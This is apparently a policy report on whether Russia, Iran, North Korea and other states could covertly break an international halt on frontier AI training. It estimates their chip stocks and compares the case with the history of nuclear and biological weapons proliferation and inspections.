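Russia, Iran and North Korea, unlike France and South Korea, have no American protection to lose. All three are already under heavy sanctions, so the threat of more would have less effect. American and Israeli forces bombed Iran in 2026, and its government is unlikely to welcome American inspectors. Globes' *האיום הבא על ישראל?* reports that Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, warned about a future body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would supervise AI.

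Russia's interests are more mixed. A halt would stop the United States and China while Russia is far behind both, so Russia might be glad to sign. It would have more reason to cheat later if it became able to train a better model than theirs.

### Russia's chips

The Russian technology company T1 estimates that the country's commercial data centres use the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and that companies have about 8,000 more on their own premises (CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026)). By the figures in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, the total is about 5,700 H100-equivalents, fewer than Mistral used to train Large 4.

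T1's count is probably too low. The same study puts Russian spending on AI accelerators in 2025 at about 63 billion roubles ($830 million). At $30,000 each, that would buy about 27,000 H100s, nearly five times the stock T1 counted. Russian buyers pay far more than the normal price, which explains part of the difference, but T1 may also have missed chips at large firms such as the state-owned bank Sberbank.

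Russia makes no advanced chips, and sanctions block it from buying Nvidia's best ones. Its supercomputers run on outdated processors, according to Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a government working group proposed letting state bodies use foreign chips for AI until Russian ones perform as well.

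Some foreign chips may arrive through third countries. In October a Chinese reseller, Runli, advertised 80 servers with 640 of Nvidia's B300 chips to Russian customers. Runli said the servers were in Malaysia and could travel through Hong Kong, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, which reports on an investigation by the research firm WireScreen. The chips would equal at least 1,280 H100s, enough to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run in about three months, and would cost around $80 million on the Chinese grey market. WireScreen found that Runli had shipped servers to Russia, including to a defence supplier, but could not confirm that any of them contained restricted Nvidia chips.

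This route is getting harder. The American licence rule of November covers Malaysia, and Dell and Supermicro have told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that they will not ship servers with Nvidia accelerators, according to *Nvidia остановила поставки ИИ-серверов сразу в четыре страны Азии* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Smugglers could instead try Kazakhstan, which is in a customs union with Russia.

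### Russian models and engineers

Sberbank and the search company Yandex lead Russian AI development. IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* reports that a growing number of other companies adapt open models instead of training their own. In November 2025 Sberbank published a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which it said it had trained from scratch. The model has 702 billion parameters, of which about 36 billion are active at a time, making it almost the same size as DeepSeek-V3. If Sberbank used as much training text as DeepSeek did, training took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, three times the draft treaty's limit.

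Independent test results for Russian models are scarce. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product, mainly for the Russian state sector. It attributes Russia's weak position in AI to sanctions, the emigration of huge numbers of specialists, and a political system that gives entrepreneurs little protection. The founder of Yandex now runs Nebius from the Netherlands and sells computing power to Microsoft.

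Kiselev makes a good case that Russia won't produce a rival to OpenAI, but a state doesn't need customers to break a halt. He quotes the historian Loren Graham, who said Russia had a long record of developing new technology and always failed to commercialise it. That record is more worrying during a halt than in a commercial race. A couple of hundred good engineers might be enough, and Sberbank and Yandex probably still have that many between them.

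### Electricity and underground data centres

Putin has called a shortage of electricity an obstacle to Russian AI, and wants more nuclear plants, large and small (Interfax's *Путин предложил разработать механизм ГЧП, чтобы строить ЦОДы для ИИ*). Russia generates about 135 GW on average, a thousand times what the Grok 4 training run drew. The shortage must therefore be of generating capacity and connections in particular places, and it would not stop Russia from powering one run of that size.

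He also wants companies to build data centres within the sites of existing power stations. Such a data centre could take its electricity before it reached the public grid, which would leave fewer records for a foreign intelligence service to find. CNews' *Путин предложил создавать государственно-частные партнерства для ускоренного строительства ЦОД* (2026) reports other plans that would make inspection or attack more difficult:

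- The governor of the Kemerovo region suggests putting data centres in disused coal pits about 300 metres deep.
- The digital ministry recommends that owners consider underground or bunker sites for strategically important data centres, to protect them from drones.
- The state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom intends to build underground data centres.

Russia has an ordinary reason for all this, since Ukrainian drones regularly hit its infrastructure. But the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the security service, sit on the president's AI commission, so the military could easily get computing power if Putin wanted a covert program.

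The Russian government plans to spend more than 70 billion roubles (about $920 million) on AI by 2030, a quarter of what South Korea has budgeted for its frontier program alone.

### Iran

Nobody has published a reliable count of Iran's AI chips. The best clue is its national AI platform, which runs in a data centre at Sharif University in Tehran. Officials expected it to reach 400 petaflops in 2026, or 4×10¹⁷ operations per second, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران*. That would take 400 H100s if officials were counting the 16-bit operations common in AI, or at least 6,000 if they meant the 64-bit operations that physicists use. The smaller number is more likely, because Iran had reportedly committed only $115 million to its AI plan, enough for fewer than 4,000 H100s.

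The platform may have much less now. A strike in April 2026 damaged the building, and Iran's first vice-president said the attackers had used a bunker-busting bomb. Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped* reports that the software survived and that the government would use private companies' capacity to restore the service.

Iran has skilled engineers, but its share of AI conference papers fell from 1.9% in 2014 to 0.5% since 2022, according to the Tehran Times. Its Persian-language models are built on open models from Meta and Google. Globes describes a project called Sahand to make Iranian AI chips, with a large facility being built near a silica plant. Silica is cheap everywhere, but Iran has no way to buy the machines that turn it into advanced processors.

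### North Korea

Evidence about North Korea comes mostly from what its researchers publish. An analyst at a South Korean state institute read their papers from 2023 to 2026 and found that the researchers had used Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 and a phone processor, all released between 2016 and 2018. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) reports her conclusion that North Korea has at least institute-scale servers, but not necessarily any large AI infrastructure. A hundred P100s would do about as much work as two H100s.

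Published papers are a poor guide to AI work that a secretive government hides. Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* reports 161 North Korean AI publications between 2017 and 2023, compared with about 860,000 from China, but the North Korean count leaves out the country's own journals. In October 2026 North Korea exhibited a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom. Outsiders can't tell whether its developers trained a model or put a new interface on a foreign one (Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*).

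Money is less of a problem for North Korea. American officials are trying to seize $1.2 billion that they link to its theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, enough to buy 40,000 H100s at the normal price. North Korea could therefore afford smuggled chips. But Kim argues in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that the country cannot develop cutting-edge models because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity.

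### What each state could train

The table assumes that each government could use its country's whole stock of chips for a single run. This overstates Russia's capacity, because its chips are spread among many owners.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1's run | Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, chips T1 counted | 5,700 | 5 days | 3 weeks | 7 years |
| Russia, if its 2025 spending bought H100s at the normal price | 27,000 | 1 day | 4 days | 18 months |
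| Iran, national platform before the strike | 400 | 10 weeks | 10 months | 100 years |
| North Korea, supposing 100 P100s | 2 | 40 years | 160 years | 20,000 years |

Russia can already train models well above the draft treaty's limit, and Iran could have exceeded it before the strike. None of the three countries could exceed the 2026 frontier with these chips.

### Help from a capable state

China is the obvious candidate to help them. Xi pledged to speed up AI cooperation with Russia when Putin visited Beijing in May 2026 (KIOS's *Putin and Xi hail their friendship and growing energy trade* (2026)), and the two countries' heads of government agreed in October to develop AI ties (China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026)). Neither article mentions chip deliveries.

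The chief executive of Russia's Sberbank said in May that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) notes that he would be competing with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for them. Huawei is now willing to sell abroad and has started supplying its Ascend 950 chips to South Korea, according to Darth Sahara's *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026). One percent of Huawei's 2026 output would more than double Russia's counted stock, and ten percent would let Russia repeat the Grok 4 training run in under six months.

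Whether Beijing would do this during a halt depends on why it had signed. A Chinese government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would oppose building it in Russia as much as in China. One that had signed mainly to slow the Americans might see a Russian program as a hedge, since it could deny involvement.

Chips could also reach Russia without Beijing's approval. If 1% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China went on to Russia, Russia's counted stock would double. Smuggling on this scale is plausible because the alleged Supermicro scheme was far larger. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the servers went through a company in Bangkok, and that the conspirators put the real servers' labels on dummies to fool compliance officers.

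A country could help another train a model without shipping it any hardware. A Russian team could log in to a Chinese data centre, as Chinese companies already do with Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and download the finished model. Six months on Huawei's site at Horinger would be enough for a training run like Grok 4's, and inspectors would have to find out for whom the chips there were being used.

People also move between these countries, so far mostly as students. North Korea sends AI students and researchers to Russia, and the director of its main AI institute complained that UN sanctions get in the way (The Moscow Times' *North Korea seeks AI collaboration with Russia* (2025)). A few dozen experienced Chinese engineers would help Pyongyang far more than all these exchanges, but they could do little there without chips.

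### How long denying chips would work

MIRI thinks a coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies could keep everyone else from making advanced AI chips, and that other states couldn't train frontier models in a reasonable time without those chips. MIRI says better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this "would take many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state". MIRI doesn't say how fast algorithms would improve, so checking the claim takes some arithmetic.

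The next table shows how long it would be before each stock could train a model as good as Grok 4 in 100 days. The first column of results assumes the computing needed keeps falling threefold a year, and the other two assume a ban on research cuts that pace to a third or a tenth.

| Stock | Threefold a year | A third of that pace | A tenth of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 27,000 H100-equivalents | 1½ years | 5 years | 15 years |
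| Russia, 5,700 | 3 years | 9 years | 29 years |
| Iran, 400 | 5 years | 16 years | 54 years |
| North Korea, 2 | 10 years | 31 years | 100 years |

Matching the estimated largest runs of mid-2026 would add about a year and a half to the times in the first column and four and a half years to those in the second. Chip failures would add more time; if a tenth of the chips broke each year, Russia's nine years would become about twelve. The North Korean row shouldn't be taken too literally, because nobody knows whether training can become 70,000 times more efficient.

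"Many years" therefore seems right for Iran and North Korea, but for Russia only if the research ban works. The ban is the weakest part of the draft, because much of this research needs only a handful of chips. Researchers short of chips also have the strongest reason to find ways to use fewer. One Russian AI director told IntelliNews that his country's focus on efficient algorithms could become a competitive strength, and North Korean teams concentrate on lightweight models because they too are short of chips. Their work so far seems to be mostly about running small models efficiently, which is easier than training large ones efficiently. AI systems that could do research would shorten all these times, though a state would also need chips to run them.

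The record of sanctions supports MIRI. After more than four years of export controls that smugglers routinely evade, Russia has perhaps one AI chip for every 350 in China by T1's count, or one for every 75 by the higher estimate. Even these controls have left a large country with good engineers with less computing power than one French start-up, or at most a few times more. A treaty that tracked every new chip from the factory should do better, provided China enforced it.

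If denial failed, MIRI proposes sabotage, citing the attacks on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent. The strike on Sharif University shows that such attacks can work against a data centre, at least for a while. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so a coalition would be much more reluctant to bomb their data centres.

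## How many states could have built nuclear and biological weapons, and how many did

No halt on AI has ever existed, so nobody can observe how many capable states would break one. The closest record is the history of nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s, American officials have counted the states that could build them, and most of those states never did.

### The forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. Nine countries have them today, the first four plus China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s and then dismantled them.

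Kennedy gave these numbers while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, as what might happen if he failed to get one. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces them to a secret memo that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had written a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, bringing the total to 12. The higher numbers came from his guess that many others could follow soon afterwards, as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level.

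In June the intelligence agencies gave a calmer view in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They also counted eight countries besides France that could build a working arsenal within a decade, but believed only China had started. The CIA still withheld the names when Lavoy wrote, and he presumed they matched McNamara's. The CIA has since released the list, which has Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa.

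| Country | Agencies' estimate of time from decision to first test | McNamara's rating of its motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Already building, test possible in 1964 | High | Tested in October 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 years | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Moderate to high | Began building an arsenal in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Unclear | Gave up its weapons research |
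| West Germany | 4–5 years | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 years | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |

McNamara's guesses about motivation predicted the outcomes better than the estimates of technical skill did. Canada was closer to a bomb than any other listed country except China, but it never tried to build one. The agencies also wrote that politics would probably matter more than wealth or skill. Eight countries are a small sample, but they are some evidence against planning a halt as if every capable state would cheat.

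Motivation is also easy to misjudge. *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (Burr, 2012) compares the 1963 estimate with one from October 1964. In 1963 the agencies expected Israel to try for a weapon unless outsiders stopped it. A year later they thought its leaders had "probably" not decided, although the prime minister had made the basic decisions in 1962. They judged India more accurately, giving better than even odds that it would decide to build weapons within a few years, though it took longer.

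Neither list of eight included Pakistan or North Korea. A 1966 estimate described Pakistan as likely to want the bomb but unable to build it without substantial outside help. China provided some of that help, including information on weapon design, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute.

The agencies estimated that a small program, with capacity for one or two weapons a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to its first test. That is roughly $1.5 billion to $2 billion in today's money, or about half the price of the chips for a training run like Grok 4's. Many governments could have afforded such a program, so cost alone can't explain why so few built one.

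### Counting states with the means

Later researchers counted capable states more carefully and got very different answers. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) reviews the earlier counts. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach 2015) presents a new dataset, which *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) extends.

| Count | What made a state capable | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Wohlstetter's team, 1977 | Had fissile material and could build a bomb within a year | 9 |
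| The same team, 1977 | Had a reactor and could build a bomb in four years | 15 more |
| Stephen Meyer, for 1982 | Had the industry, uranium and a research reactor | 34 |
| Richard Stoll, for 1992 | As Meyer, but assuming anyone could buy uranium | 48 |
| Head of the IAEA, 2004 | Had the know-how, by "some estimates" | 40 or more |
| Fuhrmann and Tkach, 1939–2012 | Could enrich uranium or extract plutonium at some time | 31 |
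| Fuhrmann, since the 1940s | The same, with new data on about 250 sites | 33 |

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, director of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, said that 40 countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons. He added that the world would be relying on their good intentions if they also had the fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). Most of them had no plant that could make either. People often misquote him. The Seattle Times' *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004) reported that more than 40 countries could retool their peaceful programs to make weapons. Greenpeace went further and claimed that he had admitted 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb "in several months".

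Sagan thinks counts of nuclear-capable states based on general industry are misleading because they leave out fissile material, the hardest part of a bomb to get. Stoll's method did not count North Korea as capable in 1992, after the country had taken plutonium-bearing fuel out of its reactor. A later dataset ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first test. Ten years after Israel had begun building its arsenal, Wohlstetter's team, which did look at fissile material, still put the country four years away from a bomb.

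Counts of states able to break an AI halt have the same problem. Counting states with engineers and universities gives a long list, while counting states with clusters large enough to pass the frontier gives a much shorter one. Sagan also separates how quickly a state could build a bomb from whether it could do so without foreign help. He notes that no state has ever built one without help, since even the American and Soviet programs relied on foreign scientists or spies.

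About a third of the states that could make fissile material went on to build nuclear weapons. The first dataset counts ten of 31, and *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts ten of 32. *Atomic Ambiguity* counts 13 states that had nuclear weapons at some time, presumably because it includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons.

The share of capable states that built nuclear weapons rises if capability is defined more strictly. In a review of Fuhrmann's book, Lodgaard reports that 13 states never got beyond laboratory quantities of fissile material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but stopped there, and ten built weapons. So half of the 20 states that could make enough for a bomb built one. This share overstates how tempting the capability is, because some of those states built the plants in order to get weapons. But it is less reassuring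 than the fact that nine of nearly 200 states have nuclear weapons.

Diplomats consider it a success that only nine states have nuclear weapons, because Kennedy feared that 25 would. But six states acquired them after his warning, and if the people who fear superintelligence are right, a single successful violation would make a halt on AI fail.

### Why most capable states abstained

American protection probably did the most to restrain the rich countries on the 1963 lists. The agencies expected West Germany's interest in a bomb to rise if Germans came to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. France had the same doubt and built its own bomb. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, argues that most allies raise the possibility of arming to get a firmer American commitment and then don't arm. The equivalent for a halt would be reliable access to American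 AI, which the June 2026 order to Anthropic put in doubt.

Domestic politics mattered too. In Sweden the generals wanted the bomb, but public opposition grew even as the country became more able to build one. The American agencies also expected political opposition to keep Japan from building one.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, turned these separate decisions into a norm. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 the agencies had predicted that such an agreement would inhibit even states that did not sign, but they thought treaties could not stop a determined government, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005).

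The State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* records that a committee advising the American government in the 1960s doubted that other states would abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely while the two superpowers kept racing. The superpowers raced for another two decades, but most other states still abstained. This is mildly encouraging for an AI halt that binds some states more tightly than others, though the NPT's non-nuclear members still complain about its unequal terms.

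Suppliers and allies acted against some governments that did want a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, and exporting countries formed a group to coordinate their controls in response. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea into cancelling a French plant for extracting plutonium. It forced Taiwan to end its program in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, who was spying for the CIA, defected. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that more countries are now considering enriching their own uranium, partly because Russia supplies so much of the world's enriched uranium.

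Some of the states that appear to have abstained had tried and failed. A 2005 study by an American national laboratory, which Sagan summarises, found that 18 countries had taken an interest in enriching uranium with centrifuges and seven had succeeded. Reaching production took 14 years on average. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, was easier, and 13 of 19 countries succeeded.

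By 1985 American analysts thought the incentives to acquire nuclear weapons were weaker than they had once believed. The cost of acquiring them had risen, the expected gains had shrunk, and nuclear power had lost some of its commercial appeal.

States could also get some of a bomb's benefits by stopping just short of one. Fuhrmann compared pairs of rival states before and after one of them learned to make fissile material. If that state showed restraint, its rival's votes at the United Nations moved 8% to 12% closer to its own. If it raced for a weapon, the two states' votes moved 10% to 32% further apart, and it ran a greater risk of a preventive attack.

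The draft AI treaty would create many such states, because it lets them keep their chips and staff. Each party could then threaten to restart training if another cheated. That might discourage cheating, but only while the parties could restart quickly, and that ability would also help a government that wanted to cheat.

### How inspectors and spies found the covert programs

Governments that did cheat often kept their programs hidden for years.

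| Program | Secret work began | Outsiders had proof | Hidden for about | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 years | IAEA samples |
| Iran, centrifuges | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | An exile group |
| Libya, centrifuges | Mid-1990s | 2003 | 8 years | Spying on its supplier |
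| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | A defector |

The starting dates are approximate, and the list leaves out any program that nobody has found.

Iraq embarrassed the IAEA most. IAEA inspectors had visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check the material Iraq declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers learned that scientists had been working on a bomb in undeclared buildings at the same site. One of their methods used huge magnets to separate uranium. Few people were looking for it because the Americans had abandoned it after the Second World War. Sagan notes that Iraq was much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated.

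North Korea was caught the fastest. It told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium once, but in 1992 chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions. The agency demanded a special inspection in 1993 and North Korea refused. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the IAEA caught it. Nobody was willing to go to war over the violation. North Korea's uranium program stayed hidden until 2010, when it showed American visitors a centrifuge plant. The Stockholm institute SIPRI reports that the country may have other plants and may have had 300 to 1,700 kg of highly enriched uranium in early 2024.

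An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in August 2002, before the plant started operating. Seven years later the United States, Britain and France exposed another plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Libya's program was further from success than Iran's. An American commission called the country an "inept bungler", and Muammar Gaddafi gave the program up in December 2003, two months after officials seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

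Intelligence agencies have also reported weapons that didn't exist. American officials said in 2003 that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found none after the invasion. The American government thought it had the kind of "credible evidence" that would permit force under the draft AI treaty.

### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked that nuclear material stayed where a government had declared it. They were unlikely to find a separate plant that a government had not declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol to deal with this.

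A state that accepts the protocol has to describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts, and report its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for particles of uranium and plutonium, which cleaning rarely removes. A plan to monitor chip factories and chip sales as well as data centres follows the same logic, because inspectors can check several records against each other.

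The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which allows stronger inspections, is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea never has, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. ElBaradei (2004) complained in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* that the agency's authority was "uneven from country to country". The states that most need watching can refuse the stronger inspections, so an AI agreement would do better to make accepting comparable inspections a condition of joining.

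### The Soviet biological weapons program

States that could make biological weapons are harder to count, because a vaccine factory has much of the equipment needed. Historians know of at least nine countries that had offensive programs in the twentieth century: Germany, France, Britain, Canada, Japan, the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. The United States gave up its program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned such weapons altogether but provided for no inspectors.

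The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it expanded its biological weapons program while the convention came into force. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause for more than a decade. Western governments got their first detailed account of the program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992.

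The Soviet biological weapons program is the most worrying case for anyone who expects whistleblowers to expose violations of an AI halt. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many more than a frontier AI lab needs, and it took 16 years for one with detailed knowledge to reach the West. A later defector, Ken Alibek, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither government could prove that it was complying.

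The Soviet program also shows how a state can hide forbidden work inside a legitimate industry. Satellite images showed the buildings but not whether the fermenters in them held vaccine or anthrax. Images of a data centre that serves ordinary customers would likewise not show whether it was also doing forbidden work.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Libya, Iran and North Korea got centrifuge technology from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he had taken centrifuge designs from a Dutch company and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He then sold the technology abroad, using a trading hub in Dubai and a parts factory in Malaysia. Dawn's *N-terrorism a real threat* reports ElBaradei's account that more than two dozen companies and individuals took part, in most cases without their governments' knowledge.

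The Khan network is mixed evidence for the claim that companies are easier to control than states. Each supplier was in a country whose police could have closed it down, but for years almost none of them did, because they didn't know what the parts were for or didn't look closely. American and British intelligence had sources inside the network for several years, but it collapsed only in the months after officials seized a ship bound for Libya in October 2003. Khan worked for a state laboratory, and how much Pakistan's army knew is still disputed. He confessed on television in February 2004, and the government pardoned him the next day.

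All of his known customers were governments, which used private suppliers mainly to get around export controls. A covert AI program would probably use companies in the same way, to buy chips or rent computing under another name.

In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540. It requires every state to control its borders and exports and to make it a crime for private actors to acquire or spread weapons of mass destruction. The Council can bind all UN members without their signatures. A similar resolution on AI could oblige a small country to police a lab that moved there, even if the country had never joined a halt.

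Resolution 1540 has had a modest effect. A committee collects reports from governments and offers help, but it can't punish anyone, and many poorer states still lack the laws or officials to carry out the resolution. It doesn't restrict the five permanent members' own weapons, which is partly why none of them vetoed it. Its adoption shows that governments find it much easier to agree to police private actors than to restrain themselves.

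### Where the comparison with AI fails

Fissile material has few uses. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3% to 5%, and weapons designers usually want more than 90%, according to SIPRI. A government has little reason to stockpile 90% uranium except for weapons and some research and submarine reactors. By contrast, the AI chips used to train a banned model are identical to those used to answer customers' questions, and a finished training run leaves no particles for inspectors to collect.

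Chips are easier to control than centrifuge parts in one respect, because only a handful of factories can make advanced AI processors, whereas Khan's suppliers could make centrifuge parts in an ordinary machine shop.

A bomb design is also much less useful by itself than a trained AI model. Investigators found a Chinese weapon design in Libya, apparently obtained through Pakistan, but Libya could not use it because it had no way to make enough enriched uranium for a weapon. A government that copied the weights of a frontier model could run them at once on a few servers. This makes AI inspections riskier than nuclear ones, because an inspector with access to the chips might steal the model. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to check what a data centre is doing without revealing its models, data or code.

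Nuclear programs were slow enough that outsiders could detect them late and still have time to act. Iran had been working on centrifuges for 17 years when the exile group exposed Natanz, and it was still years away from a weapon. In Gan's model of an AI halt, a rival catches up in a year or less, so any of the detection delays in the table would be too long.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons from the start and hired companies to help. The 1963 estimates could therefore measure the years between a political decision and a first test. American and Chinese companies already have frontier AI, so either government could acquire it in the time it takes to requisition a data centre. Companies also spread this capability by publishing their methods and, in Mistral's case, the models themselves.

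Countries lost no exports by abstaining from nuclear weapons. Canada and Japan kept their reactors and went without a weapon they would have hoped never to use. An AI halt would let companies go on selling today's models, but they have spent heavily on data centres expecting better ones. Their shareholders would lobby against a halt, whereas no comparable lobby pushed for a Canadian bomb.

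## How many states could break a halt, and how fast the number grows

Researchers' counts of the states able to build nuclear weapons range from nine to 48, depending on what they counted. A count of states able to break an AI halt depends just as much on the size of the training run. It also goes out of date faster, because the computing needed to match a given model shrinks every year.

### Sixteen states compared

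The table shows the situation in November 2026. For the United States and China, the chip column gives the whole national stock. For the others, it gives the chips that a government could most plausibly use for one training run. All chip figures except India's are in H100-equivalents, and the electricity figures are rough annual averages.

| State | Chips | Researchers | Electricity output | Control over supply | Likely motive for breaking a halt |
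|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 12 million | Thousands, in most of the leading labs | 500 GW | Designs most AI chips and licenses their export | Fear that China is cheating |
| China | About 2 million | Thousands | 1,150 GW | Makes its own chips in small numbers | Catching up, fear that the US is cheating |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 170,000, mostly under American operators | A mid-sized team, largely foreign | 20 GW | None | National ambition |
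| South Korea | 6,000, rising to 40,000 from 2027 | Several good teams | 70 GW | Memory, some advanced processors | Dependence on American models |
| Germany | 24,000 | Strong universities | 55 GW | Optics and lasers for ASML's machines | Weak |
| Saudi Arabia | 12,000 arriving | Small teams | 50 GW | None | National ambition |
| Switzerland | 10,000 | One public team | 8 GW | None | Weak |
| Israel | 8,000 | Strong for its size | 9 GW | Little | Military advantage |
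| France | 7,600 | Mistral | 60 GW | Little | Independence from American models |
| Japan | 6,000 | Company labs and start-ups | 115 GW | Chip-making equipment | Weak |
| Russia | 5,700 to 27,000 | Enough for one team | 135 GW | None | Rivalry with the US |
| United Kingdom | 5,400 | Among the best, many working for Google | 33 GW | Arm's processor designs | Weak |
| India | 38,000 of mixed types, spread among companies | Very many engineers, the best often abroad | 230 GW | None | Independence from both powers |
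| Canada | No large public cluster yet | Cohere, strong universities | 70 GW | None | Weak |
| Iran | 400 before the April strike | Few | 45 GW | None | Survival of the regime |
| North Korea | Perhaps a handful | Few | 3 GW | None | Survival of the regime |

Electricity rules out almost no state, since a training run like Grok 4's draws less than 0.2 GW. The motive column is the least reliable, and the nuclear record suggests that most states able to break a halt would not try. The table leaves out the Netherlands and Taiwan because they matter as suppliers and neither trains models near the frontier.

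Switzerland rarely appears on lists of AI powers, but in 2025 two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb applied to Falcon 180B, training it took about 6×10²⁴ FLOP, six times the draft treaty's limit. Other small, rich states could probably do the same.

### A count at three sizes

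| Size of the run | H100s needed for 100 days | States able to do it, November 2026 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | About 25 | 14 to 40 |
| As large as Grok 4's, the largest published | 145,000 | 2 | 2 to 10 |
| Beyond the estimated largest runs of mid-2026 | More than 720,000 | 2 | 1 to 2 |

The low end of the first range, 14 states, counts every state in the comparison except Iran and North Korea. Each has developers who have built large language models and could get a few hundred chips without much trouble. The central figure of 25 comes from a published count of countries where customers can rent chips good enough for training. The high end allows for states that own suitable chips but don't rent them out. Even more governments could afford the $9 million of hardware, but many would struggle to find a competent team.

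Only the United States and China control enough chips to repeat Grok 4's run in 100 days. The Emirates would be third if the first phase of Stargate UAE were running and the government seized it. A government that took a year would need only 40,000 chips. Perhaps ten states could manage the run in that time if they could also take over chips belonging to foreign companies. That is a guess, based on the rough estimate that the six G7 countries other than the United States together host 700,000 H100-equivalents.

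A training run beyond the 2026 frontier would take about 6% of the American stock of chips but more than a third of China's. China's chips are also scattered, and its Horinger site has only about 81,000. If China could not make many sites work together, only the United States could break a halt. But a run spread over a year would need only about 200,000 chips, so two states seems the better estimate.

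### What the published counts measure

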